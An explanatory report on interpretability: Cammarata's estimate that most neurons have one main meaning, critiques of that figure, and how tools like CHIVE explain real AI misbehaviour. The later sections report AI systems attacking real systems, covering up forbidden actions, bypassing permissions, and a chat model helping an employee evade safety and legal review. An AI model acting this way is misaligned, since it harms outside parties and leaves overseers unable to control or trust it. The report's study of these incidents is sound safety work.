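Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's 2023 project to label the neurons of GPT-2, is much more optimistic about what researchers can learn from a model's internals. In an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main meaning, and that the networks seemed disordered because researchers had bad tools and bad explanations.

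Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. He now thinks it detects a V shape. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples make the new label more convincing, because "cats and cars" would not have predicted them.

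Another neuron, in a large language model, responded to "pr", to encoded strings from web addresses, and to some Bengali text. Cammarata found words containing "pr" when he decoded the addresses, and found "pr" again when he translated the Bengali.

Cammarata's estimates for a whole model, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron can be active in two directions, positive and negative, called its poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do a single main job, though many of these also have minor related uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. Because a neuron's two poles could do unrelated jobs, the estimate does not mean that 90% of neurons have a single job.

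As thezvi points out, the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata had been able to interpret in 2023, though some readers compared the two. The older figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. When Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, which puts the true share by that standard between about 66% and 74%. The 2023 standard was stricter, because OpenAI scored a label by how well it predicted a neuron's activations.

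According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update" to the overall picture, because he thinks the new standard defines a single meaning too loosely and several of the examples still look to him like mixtures. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and counts the later meanings as extensions of one function. Someone else could reasonably count two functions, and the 90% figure depends on how they are counted.

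Researchers could measure how much this flexibility matters by mixing the strongest examples of two randomly chosen neurons, presenting them as a single neuron, and counting how often Cammarata's method finds one main job for it. If it often found one, the 90% would reflect the interpreter's ingenuity more than the organisation of Qwen3-32B.

Nanda also objects that even a correct label may leave out what a neuron does in combination with others. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks.

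Cammarata is more cautious than some of his admirers. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says it is "highly speculative" that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he separates observations from proposed explanations and speculation. He left the details of the language-model experiments to a technical companion paper, so the essay alone gives little support for the 90% figure. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which welcomes the essay, warns that he may be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about the implications.

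### Investigating real misbehaviour

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, but by December 2026 it was giving more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Another is that models may be getting harder to check by reading their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This also matters for the CHIVE result, because a predictor that reads only the transcript may do worse on models that write out less of their reasoning.

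Anthropic now publishes some of its investigations, including an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents and an October 2026 report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, both listed on its *Alignment* page. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in its situation led to the decision. These two questions need different evidence.

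In one of CHIVE's published investigations, a chat model had helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The investigating agent traced this to a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". This claim rests on an intervention in which the agent tested the model without the line and the model's behaviour changed.

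That experiment doesn't show that the model understood "bold" as permission to break rules. The line could instead have made the model less likely to raise objections of any kind, and removing it would have had the same result in either case. To separate these explanations, an investigator could keep the line and add a statement that it doesn't permit anyone to avoid legal review. If the model still helped, the permission explanation would look much weaker.

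Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain claims about what a model believed. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues quote two of these claims, that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" and that it "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". They warn that investigators often take such readings after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

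The first claim is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it considered bypassing them illegitimate. Reading the model's activations doesn't test that. An investigator could test it by repeating the task with a clear statement that the bypass is forbidden. But the statement might make the model suspect that it is being tested, so if it then behaved well, the reason could be either the rule or the suspicion.

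Karvonen and colleagues also point out that most of these case studies don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could have learned from the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. Agreement between the tool's findings and the transcript is still useful, but it is weaker evidence if the person using the tool had already read the transcript and knew what to look for.

### What a confident error would cost

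If a CHIVE explanation misses a cause, a developer may fix the wrong part of a prompt. For example, the developer might delete the line about being bold and think the problem is solved, when another instruction could still lead the model to help employees avoid oversight. After a real cyberattack, the same mistake could leave in place the conditions for another attack.

Wrong explanations can also spread to other models. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, using CHIVE's explanations as examples. They then gave the trained models' explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of prompt edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

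A map of neurons has a similar weakness when people combine its labels. Suppose that 90% of the labels are right, that errors are independent, and that an explanation of some behaviour uses ten of them:

chance that all ten labels are right = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

Cammarata expects the errors to shrink as the map becomes more complete, because each explanation constrains the others, as in a crossword. This may happen, but a wrong explanation can also make related wrong ones look right until enough others contradict it. If developers used the map to watch for deception, a missing or mistaken label could cause them to miss some of it.

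Errors do more harm when an agent acts on its own explanation. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez sets out a research agenda for agents that would find the source of a mistake inside a model and permanently correct it. In his main example, a family doctor tells a diagnostic system that its assumption about iron deficiency doesn't apply to patients from a particular group. The agent would then look for the components responsible, try several edits, predict their side effects and apply the best one.

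The agent could easily edit the wrong mechanism. Changing the coordinates that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B could change the model's answer to a sum, although it added almost as well without them. Editing a similar direction in a diagnostic model might correct every example the doctor supplied but leave the original assumption in place for other patients. The edit could also make the model overlook iron deficiency in patients who have it. Barez recognises this danger and wants the agent to check for side effects, but the agent can only check the cases that somebody thinks to include. Since the edit is permanent, it would affect every later patient.

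The most serious risk before a release is unwarranted reassurance, because people who accept a false explanation may stop investigating. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes a criticism by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and that it later walked back the letter.

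The two explanations could both be true. A misconfigured test could explain how Claude reached real systems, but not necessarily why it attacked them. To support the claim in the letter, investigators would need to show that Claude stops when it has clear evidence that a system is real and off limits. If lawmakers or developers accepted the reassuring explanation without that evidence, they might fix the test environment and release a model that would still attack real systems elsewhere.

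Karvonen and colleagues, who did their research in Anthropic's fellows programme, observe that laboratories' system cards usually hedge about how far to trust interpretability tools. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs only as "suggestive evidence". But a phrase such as "the model knew" sounds like an established fact when quoted without the caveats, and readers cannot tell from "suggestive" or "preliminary" how often similar claims turn out to be false.

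Their suggestion that investigators separate what the transcript shows from what only a tool revealed would help more than another general warning. Investigators could add a third category for claims they tested by changing the prompt or the model's internals. In the employee case, this category would include the effect of the line about being bold, but not any account of what the model believed.
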